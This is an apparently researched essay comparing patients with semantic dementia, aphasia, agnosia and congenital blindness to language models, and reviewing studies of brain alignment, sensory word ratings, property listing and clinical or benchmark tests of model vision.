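Semantic dementia affects knowledge gained through all the senses as well as through words. Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers explain this by proposing that a hub in the front part of the temporal lobes combines these kinds of information. Hoffman and colleagues call this the hub-and-spoke model. The spokes are separate brain areas that handle what a thing looks like, sounds like and feels like, how to use it, and what people say about it.

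According to the model, people need a hub because similarity in any one respect is a poor guide to what things are. Apples and bananas are both fruit, though they differ in shape, colour and texture, and people handle them differently. If so, a person with a damaged hub should rely on superficial resemblances. Patients with semantic dementia seem to do this, since they may deny that an emu is a bird but accept that a butterfly is one.

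Hoffman and colleagues contrast the model with an older idea, which they trace to Carl Wernicke, that a concept is just the combined activity of the brain areas for sight, sound, movement and so on. If so, only damage across much of the brain could impair every kind of knowledge at once. But semantic dementia does this with damage concentrated in one region, which is good evidence for a hub unless brain scans miss a lot of damage elsewhere.

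To test whether the hub combines features, Hoffman and colleagues had the seven patients learn two new categories of abstract pattern, A and B. Patterns in A usually had a blue background and a single square. Patterns in B usually had a different background, two shapes instead of one, and circles instead of squares. Most patterns had one feature more typical of the other category. For example, two circles on a blue background belonged to B. Over two days, participants repeatedly judged 18 patterns and learned after each answer whether it was right.

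The patients and the healthy participants both averaged 67% correct, but a closer analysis showed that the patients relied on individual features instead of combining them. With these patterns, someone who always followed just one of the three useful features would be right about 78% of the time, so the patients' score was not impressive. An average score can therefore look normal even when a person has not learned the category properly.

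E.H.O.'s first set of results is harder to explain with the hub model, because a damaged hub should cause trouble with pictures as well as words. But her brain had shrunk mainly on the left. If the left side of the hub is more closely connected to the language areas, mild damage there might affect words first.

### What blind people know about colour

All these patients had seen the world before their illness or injury. People blind from birth show what someone can learn about appearance without ever seeing. Since the 1980s, several studies have asked blind people which colours are most alike. Their judgements often resemble those of sighted people, although they vary more from person to person. The cognitive scientist Trott reviews these studies in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* as evidence against the philosopher John Locke's view that people blind from birth could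 not understand colour at all.

In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various objects commonly are, and how likely two randomly picked examples of an object are to be the same colour. The objects included natural things (such as bananas), artefacts whose colour has a purpose (such as stop signs), and artefacts whose colour is mostly a matter of taste (such as trousers).

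On the question about common colours, sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did. But the two groups did equally well on the question about matching colours. Both thought that two bananas or two fire engines were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar explanations, attributing the colours of natural things to processes such as growth and evolution, and those of artefacts to people's needs, such as making something easy to see.

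Blind people's reasoning made sense even when they disagreed with sighted people about a colour. Almost all the sighted participants said that white fur hides polar bears in the snow, while some blind participants thought polar bears were black because the colour would help them absorb heat.

Blind people must have learned many of the facts they know, such as that strawberries are red, from language. People rarely need to say that two fire engines are more likely to be the same colour than two pairs of trousers, so blind people are less likely to have learned this directly from what others say. Kim and her colleague Marina Bedny argue that blind people infer it from understanding why things have the colours they do. In their view, this distinguishes people from programs that learn only from statistical patterns in text.

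This explanation fits the results well, but it does not show that language provided everything needed for the inference. Blind people also touch fruit, wear clothes and use tools, which could teach them how natural things differ from artefacts. Their knowledge does not replace vision either, since a blind person who can explain why strawberries are red still cannot pick out the ripe ones by colour. Trott says the comparison is meant to show that people can understand visual concepts without having seen them, not that blind people and language models are alike.

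### Predictions for a system that has only words

None of these people learned from words alone, so their cases are only indirect evidence about a system that did. C.K.'s case suggests that good answers about appearance would not show that such a system could recognise anything. It might describe a duck correctly and still fail to identify one if it were later given a camera. But C.K. had learned what things look like by seeing them, whereas a system that learned only from words should have gaps in its knowledge where people seldom describe what they see, such as which breeds of dog have floppy ears.

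If visual and verbal meaning have separate stores, the system would have only the verbal one, and adding a camera would not give it visual knowledge until it had learned from the images. If there is one store with several routes into it, words could already have supplied much of the knowledge, and the system would mainly have to learn to connect images to it. Optic aphasia suggests that such a system might know what an object was but fail to name it because of a poor connection.

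Based on the studies of colour knowledge, we would expect a system that relies on word associations to answer correctly that grass is green but to do worse on questions such as what colour the inside of a melon is. Without visual input, it could name a patch of colour only if given a description or a numerical code.

Semantic dementia shows that fluent, grammatical speech is poor evidence of knowledge. A system that had learned only grammar and common phrases should make mistakes like those of the patients, such as calling a butterfly a bird. But the patients also fail many verbal questions about what things are, so a system that reliably answers such questions must have some information they have lost, even if it has never sensed anything. The hub account allows for this, because the way people talk about apples and bananas could teach the system that both are fruit. The system would still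 lack whatever the hub can learn only from the senses and from handling things.

Blind people's answers about colour suggest a more specific test. A system that only tracked which words occur together should be good at naming the common colours of things but worse at judging whether two examples of the same thing would have the same colour. Blind people agree less about common colours than sighted people do, but judge matches equally well. If the system also judged matches well, including for objects whose colours people rarely discuss, simple word associations would be unlikely to explain its answers.

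## The argument from patients to language models

Some sceptics draw a broader conclusion from patients with aphasia, which is that language models cannot think. Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, made a popular version of this case in an essay for The Verge. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes the main premise, that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". The argument has four steps:

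1. People who have lost most of their language can still think.
2. So human thought depends on brain systems other than the language network.
3. A language model learns from language, and its internal activity resembles activity in the language network.
4. So a language model has the part that talks but lacks the parts that think and understand.

Riley concludes only that we have "little reason to believe" that better models of language will match human intelligence. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presents the essay as making the stronger claim that they never will.

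### What the neuroscientists conclude

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues did much of the research behind this argument, but they do not draw its conclusion. Mahowald and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, distinguish between formal and functional competence. Saying "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence, because the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer word "cabinet". Working out whether the keys would fit in a pocket takes functional competence.

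Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. They think it is equally wrong to reject language models as models of human language because they reason badly, since the brain's language areas cannot do mathematics either. In 2024, they judged that learning to predict words had given language models formal competence but not reliable functional competence. GPT-3, for instance, did well at adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones.

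However, they say that functional competence is not out of reach for models that learn from language, because text contains so much information about the world. They use the brain to infer how a good model might be organised. They speculate that it would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. These might emerge during training, or developers could build them in. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposes a design with built-in separation, in which a language model translates a question into a program and a separate system reasons with it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also draws a design lesson, that models should use language for input and output but not for their internal representations.

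The distinction between shallow and deep understanding comes from Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues. One of their examples is the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." Shallow understanding is enough to know who transferred what, while deep understanding involves building a mental model of the scene, in which the man might scrape the glue off with a knife or press the two pieces together.

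They argue that the language network provides only shallow understanding. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to sensible sentences, so its response seems not to depend on whether a sentence fits what the person knows about the world. It also works on at most eight to ten words at a time, according to Fedorenko's interview in Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025).

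Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding requires exportation, in which the language network passes information to other brain systems that build models of minds, objects and places. The best evidence is for exportation to the systems that model minds. A brain area called the right temporo-parietal junction responds when people read about what a character believes, even if they aren't asked about it. It also responds to silent films that make viewers think about mental states. The evidence for other kinds of exportation is weaker, and Casto and colleagues cite a study in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the brain areas for seeing motion.

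Their clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding are early language models such as GPT-2 (2019). They add that later text-only models can develop specialised parts for non-linguistic thinking without anyone building them in. They leave open whether AI systems need separate modules to understand deeply. In the interview, Fedorenko likewise compares the language network only to "early LLMs" (large language models).

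### One learning process can build several systems

The evidence from patients shows only that language and thought use separate systems in the adult brain. A single learning process might still be able to produce both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained one artificial network to recognise both faces and objects. The network developed a distinct part for each task, although nobody had designed it to.

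Learning to predict text could have a similar effect. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, which may require working out who could have committed the crime, why they would want to, and whether a bullet could have come through the window. They suggest that a network learns such skills more easily if each uses different neurons (the units inside its layers), because learning one skill then doesn't disrupt the others.

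They looked for this kind of division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning relied on largely different neurons. The sets of most important neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks of the same kind and by 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

This could simply reflect vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. But GPT-2 also represents the meanings of such words, and it showed only a broad division between language and everything else. It could not do the reasoning tasks. These results fit Casto and colleagues' view that early models understood language only shallowly and that later ones may understand it more deeply.

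The six models had also been trained to follow instructions, so they did not learn from text prediction alone. Han and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that this training leaves a model's internal organisation largely unchanged. If so, most of the division probably arose while the models were learning to predict text.

### What resembling the language network means

To compare a model with the brain, researchers test how well the model's activations predict brain activity. Participants read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and the researchers run the same text through the model. They then fit a formula that converts activations into predicted brain activity, and test it on new passages. The raw score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual activity. Because brain recordings are noisy, researchers often divide this by $c$, which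 measures how well other people's recordings predict the same activity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{c}$$

If $r$ were 0.2 and $c$ were 0.4, the score would be 0.5, meaning the model would predict the activity half as well as other people's brain activity would.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to eight models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in their training. The score peaked after about 8 billion tokens and then levelled off, although training continued to about 300 billion. Scores on grammar tests also levelled off early, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar link with grammar. During training, models come to predict activity in one half of the brain better than in the other,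 and this difference emerges along with formal competence, not functional competence.

These results support the comparison with the language network, but they count against the conclusion that models have nothing else. AlKhamissi and colleagues' models kept improving at knowledge and reasoning after they had stopped becoming more like the language network, just from further training to predict text. Mahowald and colleagues point out that models can pass common-sense tests by using flawed shortcuts, so some of this improvement may come from word associations.

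The method cannot show that a model lacks other abilities, because having them does not lower its score. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used only 128 units from each model, chosen because they responded selectively to language, so the score reflects the part of the model most likely to resemble the language network. Untrained models with random parameters scored about half as high as trained ones, so a moderate score does not prove that a model knows any English.

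Many of these comparisons involve small models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several studies in which larger models did better. But a larger model also gives the formula more numbers to use, and when AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for this, size was not a reliable predictor of the score. Extending results from models of this size to the largest ones would be risky, since even GPT-3 was far bigger.

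Models may also contain information that corresponds to brain areas outside the language network. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters into six "experts", one for each of six domains, including spatial, numerical and social content. They made each expert either by instructing the model to focus on the domain or by training it further. For each domain, they then ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity in the associated brain areas.

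In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the matching experts ranked above chance on average, and in 12 the result was statistically significant. Telling a model to be an expert on an unrelated subject, such as restoring vintage typewriters, did not have a comparable effect. But the relevant information could be as simple as how much a passage is about places or people. That would help predict activity in brain areas for places or people even if the model did no spatial or social reasoning.

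### Whether language supplies much of intelligence

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) hold that thought could survive the loss of language even if language has contributed a great deal to it. They accept that language and other kinds of thinking use partly separate brain areas, but argue that separate systems can still affect each other. For example, vision is separate from language, yet hearing a word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them.

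Lupyan and colleagues view a language as a store of useful concepts that many people worked out over time. Almost anyone can learn number words, for example, though very few people could invent them. People without number words have trouble representing exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle to understand other people's beliefs. Adults with aphasia do not have marked trouble with this, and Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language may matter mainly for developing the ability.

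If they are right, a model that learns to predict text also learns these concepts, and with them much of what makes human thinking powerful. Lupyan and colleagues therefore object to dividing a model's abilities into formal and functional competence. A model may use different mechanisms to make verbs agree and to diagnose a patient, but they think this would not show that its diagnoses are independent of language. Their disagreement with Mahowald and colleagues is only partial, because both groups think that language helps people develop non-linguistic abilities.

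Some of the human evidence is disputed. For example, Benn and colleagues did not replicate the finding that people with aphasia have particular trouble sorting things by a single feature. Most children who learn the word "seven" can also see and touch seven things. Language might therefore transform the thinking of a creature that already perceives objects, but not be enough to produce thinking by itself.

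*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models make it more plausible that language alone can be enough to acquire strong inferential abilities, since the models acquire theirs from it. It cautions that people may acquire theirs differently, because they doubtless learn many concepts, such as objects and causes, without language. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. They predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

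### Mathematics as evidence

Language models' poor reasoning used to be good evidence for the sceptics, but the models now solve open research problems in mathematics. They cannot be remembering the answers, because nobody had written them down. In people, mathematics relies on the multiple demand network and not on the language network, so a system with only the equivalent of a language network should be unable to do it. Either these models contain something that performs the same function as the multiple demand network, or they do mathematics in another way.

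Sceptics can reply that developers also train such models on checked answers, so success in mathematics is poor evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. Mahowald and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether a model was specially trained for a task before drawing conclusions from its success.

But this reply also weakens the argument. If training on checked answers is what makes models good at mathematics, today's models do not learn only from language, and the argument does not apply to them. If it is not, they learned to reason by predicting text, and the argument's conclusion is false. Sceptics can still claim that text prediction alone would never produce this ability, but that is a claim about a training method, not about the models people now use.

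A model that reasons well may still depend on language for problems that people can solve without it. S.A. found the rules in number lists although he could hardly understand a sentence. Models do better on many tasks if they first write out intermediate steps, which Lupyan and colleagues compare to inner speech.

Mathematics also suits a system that learns from text, because a written proof contains almost everything a reader needs to check it, whereas a description of a carrot leaves out its taste. Mathematical ability is therefore good evidence of knowledge that is non-linguistic in use, but little evidence of knowledge about colours, textures or smells. Sceptics can still make the narrower argument that a text-only model has nothing equivalent to the brain's sensory systems and lacks whatever people can learn only through them.

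### The same patients as a warning to both sides

The patient S.A. would fail almost any written exam, yet he solves difficult matrix puzzles, so failing a verbal test does not prove a lack of understanding. Semantic dementia shows that fluency does not prove understanding.

Sceptics claim that language models talk without thinking. Semantic dementia is more useful to them than aphasia, because people with semantic dementia can still speak fluently as they lose their knowledge of what words mean. Aphasia shows only that people can think without being able to talk. But people with semantic dementia learned to speak while their knowledge was intact, and many can still solve matrix puzzles, so they are not an example of speech without any thought.

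The lesson from aphasia applies to models because a test of functional competence usually requires some formal competence too. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer when asked whether a carrot floats in a language that was rare in its training text, but answers correctly in English. The mistake reflects poor knowledge of the other language, not ignorance about carrots. Researchers tested S.A. with pictures and lists of numbers to avoid this problem. With a text-only model, they can change the language, put the problem into code or numbers, ask the model to choose between answers, or examine its activations.

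Researchers credit S.A. with reasoning because he passes other tests. The comparison with aphasia therefore gives no reason to think that a model knows an answer if it fails every version of the question and its activations contain no sign of the right answer.

### A test for exportation in models

Casto and colleagues set out three criteria for strong evidence that the brain exports information from the language network. They wrote the criteria for brain scans, but researchers could adapt each one to language models.

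| | In the brain | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The area responds to one kind of content, such as other people's thoughts | The neurons respond to one kind of content, such as locations, and not to other difficult text |
| Separate identification | Researchers find the area in each person with a localiser task | Researchers find the neurons in each model with a task that people could do without language |
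| Strong response to language | The area responds above its baseline, ideally about as strongly as to other material | The neurons respond to ordinary sentences about as strongly as to the non-linguistic task |

Specificity matters because if an area responds to many things, its activity could reflect any of them. Identifying areas separately in each individual is even more important for models than for people, because neurons in the same position in two models may have unrelated functions. The last criterion excludes areas that respond slightly more to some passages than to others but never rise above their baseline, since such areas are unlikely to contribute much.

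To test whether a text-only model works out where things are when it reads a story, researchers could start by giving it grids of symbols. They could ask which symbol is to the left of another, then ask it to count the symbols in the same grids. Neurons that respond more to the position questions than to the counting questions are candidates for spatial processing, as long as they do not also respond to arithmetic or difficult grammar.

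Next, the model reads a story in which the carrots are in the cellar, to the left of the stairs. The candidate neurons should respond about as strongly as they did to the grids. A model has no resting state to serve as a baseline, so the researchers would need to compare this response with the response to an equally long story about something else, such as a quarrel. The grids are still text, so pictures would be a cleaner test, but only a vision-language model could use them, and such a model might have learned about space from images.

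Casto and colleagues point out that activity in the right area does not guarantee deep understanding, because someone can try to build a mental model from a confusing description and fail. Besides a strong response in the candidate neurons, the language model should therefore also answer questions about the cellar correctly. Researchers could then use activation patching, copying in the candidate neurons' activations from a story in which the carrots are to the right of the stairs. If the language model now answers "right", it was using those neurons to keep track of the carrots.

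Han and colleagues have already met part of this standard. They identified the neurons in each model separately and found that arithmetic problems in different formats, such as digits and words, relied on the same ones. But each of their tasks required an answer, whereas Casto and colleagues want to know when exportation happens in ordinary comprehension. Researchers would have to record the candidate neurons while the model reads the story, before anyone asks about the carrots. If the neurons responded only after the question, that would suggest the model works out the scene only when asked.

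## Behavioural tests of sensory and visual knowledge

Questions about how things look, sound or feel are a more informative test of a text-only model when people can easily answer them from experience but seldom write the answers down. A model could have learned that carrots are orange and velvet is soft from statements in its training text.

Psychologists have collected many answers to questions like these by asking people to rate words on numerical scales. One scale, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly people experience a thing by smelling it. Outside the published ratings, hardly anyone would write that a carrot rates a 1 for smell.

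### Rating words by sense

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings from four language models. The human ratings came from two published collections, the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales that do not mention a particular sense or movement, such as how good, exciting, large or easy to imagine a thing is. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or the torso.

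GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on text and images. All four models are now old, and Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023.

They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares the order in which people and a model place the words. If no two words tie, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

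where $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. Suppose people rank five words by smell as garlic, rose, carrot, chair, justice, and a model swaps garlic with rose and carrot with chair. Four words are one place off, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

On most of the non-sensory scales, the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings above 0.5. The correlations were significantly lower on the scales for the senses and body parts. People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people, and those people with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

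| Model | Learned from images | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sample sizes make this pattern more convincing. Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensory scale, but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part. Small samples tend to miss differences, so the models should have passed more easily on the senses and body parts.

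Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models' ratings reflect the same similarities between words as people's ratings do. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance are also counted. The researchers treated each word's ratings as coordinates, measured the distance between every pair of words, and correlated the models' distances with people's. Agreement was much lower on the body-part scales, which concern movement, than on the non-sensory scales in both the GPT models and Google's. On the sensory scales, it was also much lower for Google's two models, but only slightly lower for the two GPT models.

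Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sensations, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The questions may also have contributed. The original instructions ask how much "you" experience something. A model replied that it had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. They also had to replace a picture of the five body parts with a description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a similar comparison, left out the body-part ratings because the human instructions relied on pictures.

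With the new wording, the test measures how well a model predicts what people will say. GPT-4 can do well at rating how exciting a word feels without feeling any excitement. The sensory scales also require less knowledge than their names suggest. A model can give "carrot" a high rating for sight if it knows that people experience carrots by looking at them, even if it doesn't know that carrots are orange.

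GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely than GPT-3.5's did, especially on scales related to sight. Xu and colleagues calculated how strongly people's ratings on each scale correlated with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% in the comparison between Gemini and PaLM.

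Learning from images may explain this, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has published few details of how it trained either model. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so a model can apparently reach that level without images.

### Whether models copy the ratings

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms have been public since 2019 and 2020, so the models' training data may include them. Xu and colleagues checked some of the models' best results against other collections of human ratings and mostly found similar agreement, but those collections are public too.

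Copying is a better explanation for high scores than for low ones. The Lancaster ratings were also public, so a model that had memorised them would have done well on the senses and body parts. Copying could still explain the overall pattern if the models had memorised more of one collection than the other.

A model can also benefit from ratings of words that are not in the test. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and then tested it on 1,572 others. The distances between words in the model's ratings correlated with those in people's ratings at 0.19 before this training and 0.72 after it. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation to 0.58, so the model had not simply memorised the ratings of English words.

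The model received no new sensory input during this training. Practice with ratings can't fully explain a high score, because ratings of one set of words give little information about the words in another. The model must already have had information about the test words, and it probably learned how people use the scales. If so, its low score before training underestimated how much information it had.

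The benefit depended on the form of the training. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory ratings presented as questions and answers, its own ratings hardly improved.

### Listing what comes to mind

In a property-generation task, the model has to choose which properties to list, whereas a rating question specifies the property. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models two property-generation tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In the first, the model read one of 293 abstract nouns and listed four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. Someone who reads "art" might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity.

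The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each word, they calculated the share of answers in each category. For each category, they then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, and averaged the four correlations. A model scores well if it gives emotional answers to the same words as people do, even if the answers differ.

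The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a correlation of about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 for two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. In the second task, which had different words and categories, the best model scored 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people. The models did better on the concrete words in that task, scoring between 0.29 and 0.53.

The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned sensations and movements about as often as people did, but for different words. The models' answers were much more like one another's than like people's, even when the models came from different companies. Larger models were not reliably better, since GPT-OSS scored 0.30 with 20 billion parameters and 0.20 with 120 billion.

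The human figures describe groups, and individual people agree much less. In the second task, about 30 people responded to each word. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the correlation $R$ between the averages of two groups of $n$ people to the correlation $r$ between two individuals:

$$R = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $R = 0.91$ and $n = 30$, $r$ is only about 0.25. If people differ at random around a shared pattern, one person's answers would correlate with the group average at $\sqrt{rR}$, or about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is below 0.48, but much closer to it than to 0.91. However, each model's score was an average over ten runs, and ten runs that differed as much as ten people do would have scored about 0.84.

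Differences in how the answers were sorted may have widened the gap further. Chlapanis and colleagues used a language model to sort the models' answers, and for three of the tested models they checked that a human sorter would have given nearly the same scores. But the original psychologists had sorted the people's answers. If the two teams applied the categories differently, that could have lowered every model's score without changing the human figure.

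### Why ratings and lists give different results

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, each measuring agreement with a statement such as "I relate this word to color". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. Because people disagree in their ratings, the highest score a model could expect is 0.89 according to the paper's main text and 0.78 according to its appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best models rate words almost as well as the test can measure.

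The largest models did especially well on the senses, unlike most of the 2023 models that Xu and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the sensory scales but only 0.12 on the single movement scale. Images again seemed unnecessary, since the text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the sensory scales, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also takes images, scored 0.30.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant information but do not retrieve it as people do. A rating question about colour mentions colour explicitly, whereas listing an object's properties requires thinking of colour unprompted. The difference resembles that between recognising an answer and recalling it, two abilities that were also dissociated in the agnosia patient H.J.A.

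The models' different results on the two tasks may also come from their training and their lack of personal experience. Training to predict text encourages a model to produce words that often occur together, which is why Chlapanis and colleagues expect too many verbal associations. People can also draw on their own lives when they list properties, while a model has never been to a concert. Leaving concerts out of its answers about art therefore doesn't necessarily mean it doesn't know how people feel about them. The first-person wording can't explain the whole difference, because the rating statements also use "I" and the models handled them well. Researchers could test the role of personal experience by asking a model to list what people would say.

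So a poor list is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two small models that track several of the rated properties, which fits the view that models have information that they leave out of their answers.

### Clinical tests of vision

Vision-language models can take many of the tests that neuropsychologists give to patients. Between August and November 2024, a team of vision researchers gave 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were then among the best models. Twenty-nine of the tests came from standard clinical test batteries, and the other 22 came from a collection based on well-known psychology experiments. The team compared the models' scores with published scores for healthy adults or, where there were none, with scores from 60 people they tested online.

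The team divided the tests into three levels.

| Level | What the test requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Judging simple features | Are two lines the same length? Are they parallel? |
| Middle | Working out which parts belong together | Name three overlapping letters. Find a shape hidden in a larger figure. |
| High | Recognising things | Name a silhouette. Match photographs of an object from different angles. |

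On average, the models did slightly better than people on the high-level tests and much worse on the other two levels. Clinicians usually consider a patient impaired if they score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests for which the team had a standard deviation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50.

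These counts may exaggerate the problem. On tests that nearly every healthy adult passes, the standard deviation is tiny, so a few mistakes count as impairment. Some of the tests had only five items. The results for overlapping letters are more persuasive. The models named three letters as well as people did when the letters stood side by side, but considerably worse when they overlapped. The task and the type of image stayed the same, so the overlap must have caused the difficulty.

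Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the good scores, because most of the images could not have been in the training data. The team scanned some from clinical booklets that are not available online and generated many others themselves. But even a new silhouette of a dog shows a familiar kind of object, and the web contains vast numbers of pictures with captions that name such objects, but few with captions that compare the lengths of two lines.

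### A profile unlike agnosia

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of abilities for evaluating AI systems, notes that in people, too, low-level or high-level perception can be impaired without the other. People with associative agnosia see well but fail to recognise things. The models showed the opposite pattern, naming the object in a drawing but failing to compare two lines.

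Apperceptive agnosia fits the models' poor low-level scores better. But people like D.F., who cannot tell shapes apart, also have trouble recognising objects by shape. Integrative agnosia is the closest match. C.K., who had it, could not separate overlapping drawings, and the models had similar trouble with overlapping letters and shapes. But C.K. also failed to recognise most line drawings of single objects, which the models named easily.

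The models' profile therefore matches none of these conditions. The mismatch is not paradoxical, because a system that learns from captioned pictures could learn to identify a dog without judging lengths or angles accurately. A patient's brain learned to recognise dogs differently, so damage to it does not reveal which abilities a model needs for recognition.

The comparison is also incomplete because the team left out drawing tests, which clinicians rely on to classify agnosia, after judging them unsuitable for the models. Tests designed for people often require movement as well as sight. *KidVis* (2026), a set of visual tests based on children's abilities, avoids this problem by building on a clinical test that requires no movement.

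The type of task could also explain part of the profile. In most of the high-level tests the models had to name something, while in many of the others they had to compare images, so they might have been bad at comparison rather than at low-level vision. But the type of task cannot explain the whole profile, because the models had trouble naming overlapping letters and did well at matching objects seen from different angles.

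### Newer models

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind on later tests. Those tests do not repeat the earlier 51, so their scores cannot show how much vision has improved since 2024.

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 388 questions about skills that children develop early, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting a difference between two patterns. They excluded images that contain a lot of text or require cultural knowledge. The best model in the January 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. In a pilot study, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. On questions about following lines, Gemini got 13.2% right, GPT-5.2 got 31.6% and adults got 89.5%.

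These questions require an answer in words, so they may miss some visual ability. A person solving a maze would normally draw the route. Chen and colleagues therefore had image-generating models mark their answers on the pictures. They found promising gains in following lines and spotting differences, though the models were still unreliable. Doctors face a similar problem when testing people with optic aphasia, who have trouble naming objects they see but can often mime how to use them.

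The most recent scores come from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 13 November 2026), which tested eight models on 2,876 questions that ordinary people find easy. A model got credit for a question if at least one of three attempts was right. GPT-6 Astra did best with 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting, though that was still the highest counting score of any model.

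The selection of questions makes the gap look larger than it would be in everyday use. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, and then removed questions that models already answered reliably. This is a sensible way to find remaining weaknesses, but it will show people ahead even if the general difference is small. A counting score of 27.5% therefore does not mean that the model miscounts most of the things people show it.

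### Answering without looking

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Someone who asks which disease an X-ray shows probably has a patient with symptoms, and the wording and answer options may narrow the possibilities further.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four models the questions from six widely used visual tests without the images. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This figure is a ratio:

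$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Lucky guesses can account for part of the ratio. On a test with four options per question, a model that gets half the answers right with images and guesses without them would score $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. Luck cannot explain the most striking result, though. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored on average over 10% higher than radiologists.

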